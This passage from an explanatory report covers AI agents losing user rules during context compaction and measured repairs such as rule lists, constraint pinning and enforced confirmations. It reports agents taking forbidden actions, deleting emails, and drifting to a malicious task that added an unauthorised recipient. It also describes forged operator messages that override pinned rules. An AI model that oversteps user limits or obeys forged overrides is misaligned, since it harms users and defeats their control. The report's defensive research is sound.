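| A summary that kept the constraints | 0 of 100 |
| A summary that left them out | 87 of 100 |

Shortening a conversation is therefore safe in these tasks if the constraints survive. The 87% overstates how often losing them leads to harm, because the researchers chose four tasks that had already produced many violations. Across the full set of ten tasks, the rate was 62%, ranging from 30% to 92% depending on the model. The experiment also doesn't measure how often real summarisers drop constraints, because the researchers removed them deliberately.

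Keeping the constraints didn't always prevent violations. In a separate set of six tasks, agents that could see all their constraints and had a forbidden action available still took it in 9% of 300 runs. When no forbidden action was available, no agent caused an unauthorised effect, even when the constraints were missing.

### Storing rules apart from the summary

The simplest repair is to tell the summariser to preserve the user's rules. When Wang and colleagues added this instruction to Anthropic's prompt, retention in the chat conversations rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3, but both models still lost most of the rules.

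The researchers had more success when they stopped relying on the summariser to preserve rules. Instead, a small language model reads each user message as it arrives and copies any lasting rule into a separate list, which the software adds to the end of the summary after compaction. This kept 90% to 95% of the rules, and the agent model then chose the permitted action in 93% to 96% of tests, up from about 54%. Reading the user messages in a 100,000-token conversation took at most 13 seconds on the researchers' hardware, and a small fraction of a second when it contained only one.

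The system was weakest on rules about which actions the agent may take, missing about 12% of them. Those are the rules that would stop an agent from deleting or sending something. An agent can also disobey a rule that is on the list, as the 13 failures in the inbox experiment show. The list also needs to be updated when a user lifts a rule, for example by saying "go ahead and delete them", or the software will keep repeating it.

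Chen tested a similar repair called constraint pinning, in which the software re-inserts the exact text of the rule after every compaction. Violations fell to 0% in all seven models. The pinned text took up only about 47 tokens, which is trivial in a long conversation. Pinning didn't make the agents too cautious either. In a test with three models, they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was simply part of the full conversation.

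Pinning works only for rules that the software can identify and quote, so a preference that a user only implied would still be lost. Pinning can also fail if later text appears to cancel the rule. When Chen inserted a fake operator message saying that a new policy replaced the pinned one, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the pinned rule as one that the conversation could not override reduced the rate only to 10%, because the model could not reliably distinguish real operator messages from forged ones.

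A third option is to put the rule in the system prompt, which some agent software does not compact. In Chen's tests with three models, compaction then caused no violations. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule came from a user's instruction, and by 45 when it came from a stored memory. But the operator usually controls the system prompt, so this does little for a user who thinks of a condition halfway through a job. An operator could let the software copy such conditions there, but the software would then have the same problem of identifying them.

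### What agent developers document

Some developers describe which parts of a conversation survive compaction. According to Chen, Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework says that compaction preserves system messages. TechBriefly's *openclaw ai agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for meta director* (2026) quotes OpenClaw's documentation as saying that automatic compaction "summarizes older conversation into a compact summary entry". Neither description guarantees that a rule typed by a user will remain.

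Widely used tools can lose such rules too. Chen tested the context managers of several frameworks for building agents. With DeepSeek as the agent, violations reached 65% with a summarising component in LangGraph, 95% with LangMem's summariser and 100% with an AutoGen component that keeps only recent messages. Each figure comes from 20 test sessions and does not measure how often users of these tools have such problems.

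Another approach is to keep the full conversation where the agent can look things up. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes exported data from Anthropic's Claude app, in which the model received a note after each compaction that a file held the complete transcript. The model later failed to retrieve the older text, apparently because a safety filter had flagged the chat. This is one person's account, and the lookup may normally work. Even then, an agent may not use it, because a fluent summary gives no sign that a rule is missing.

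An agent can lose its task as well as its rules. *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) quotes an OpenAI report from October 2026 about an agent that turned to an unrelated malicious email task after a context reset. The agent wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to a message but never ran them. Zava recommends that the software reload both the task and the agent's permissions before allowing another tool call.

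Unlike repairs that add text to the prompt, permissions that software enforces don't depend on the model reading and obeying a rule. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, the deletion tool didn't require the user's confirmation. Requiring it would have blocked the deletions in all 30 sessions, including the two in which the rule had survived. This protection suits a few clearly defined actions, such as deleting, paying or sending. It can't enforce an instruction like "use the primary source, not a summary of it", which still has to reach the model as text.
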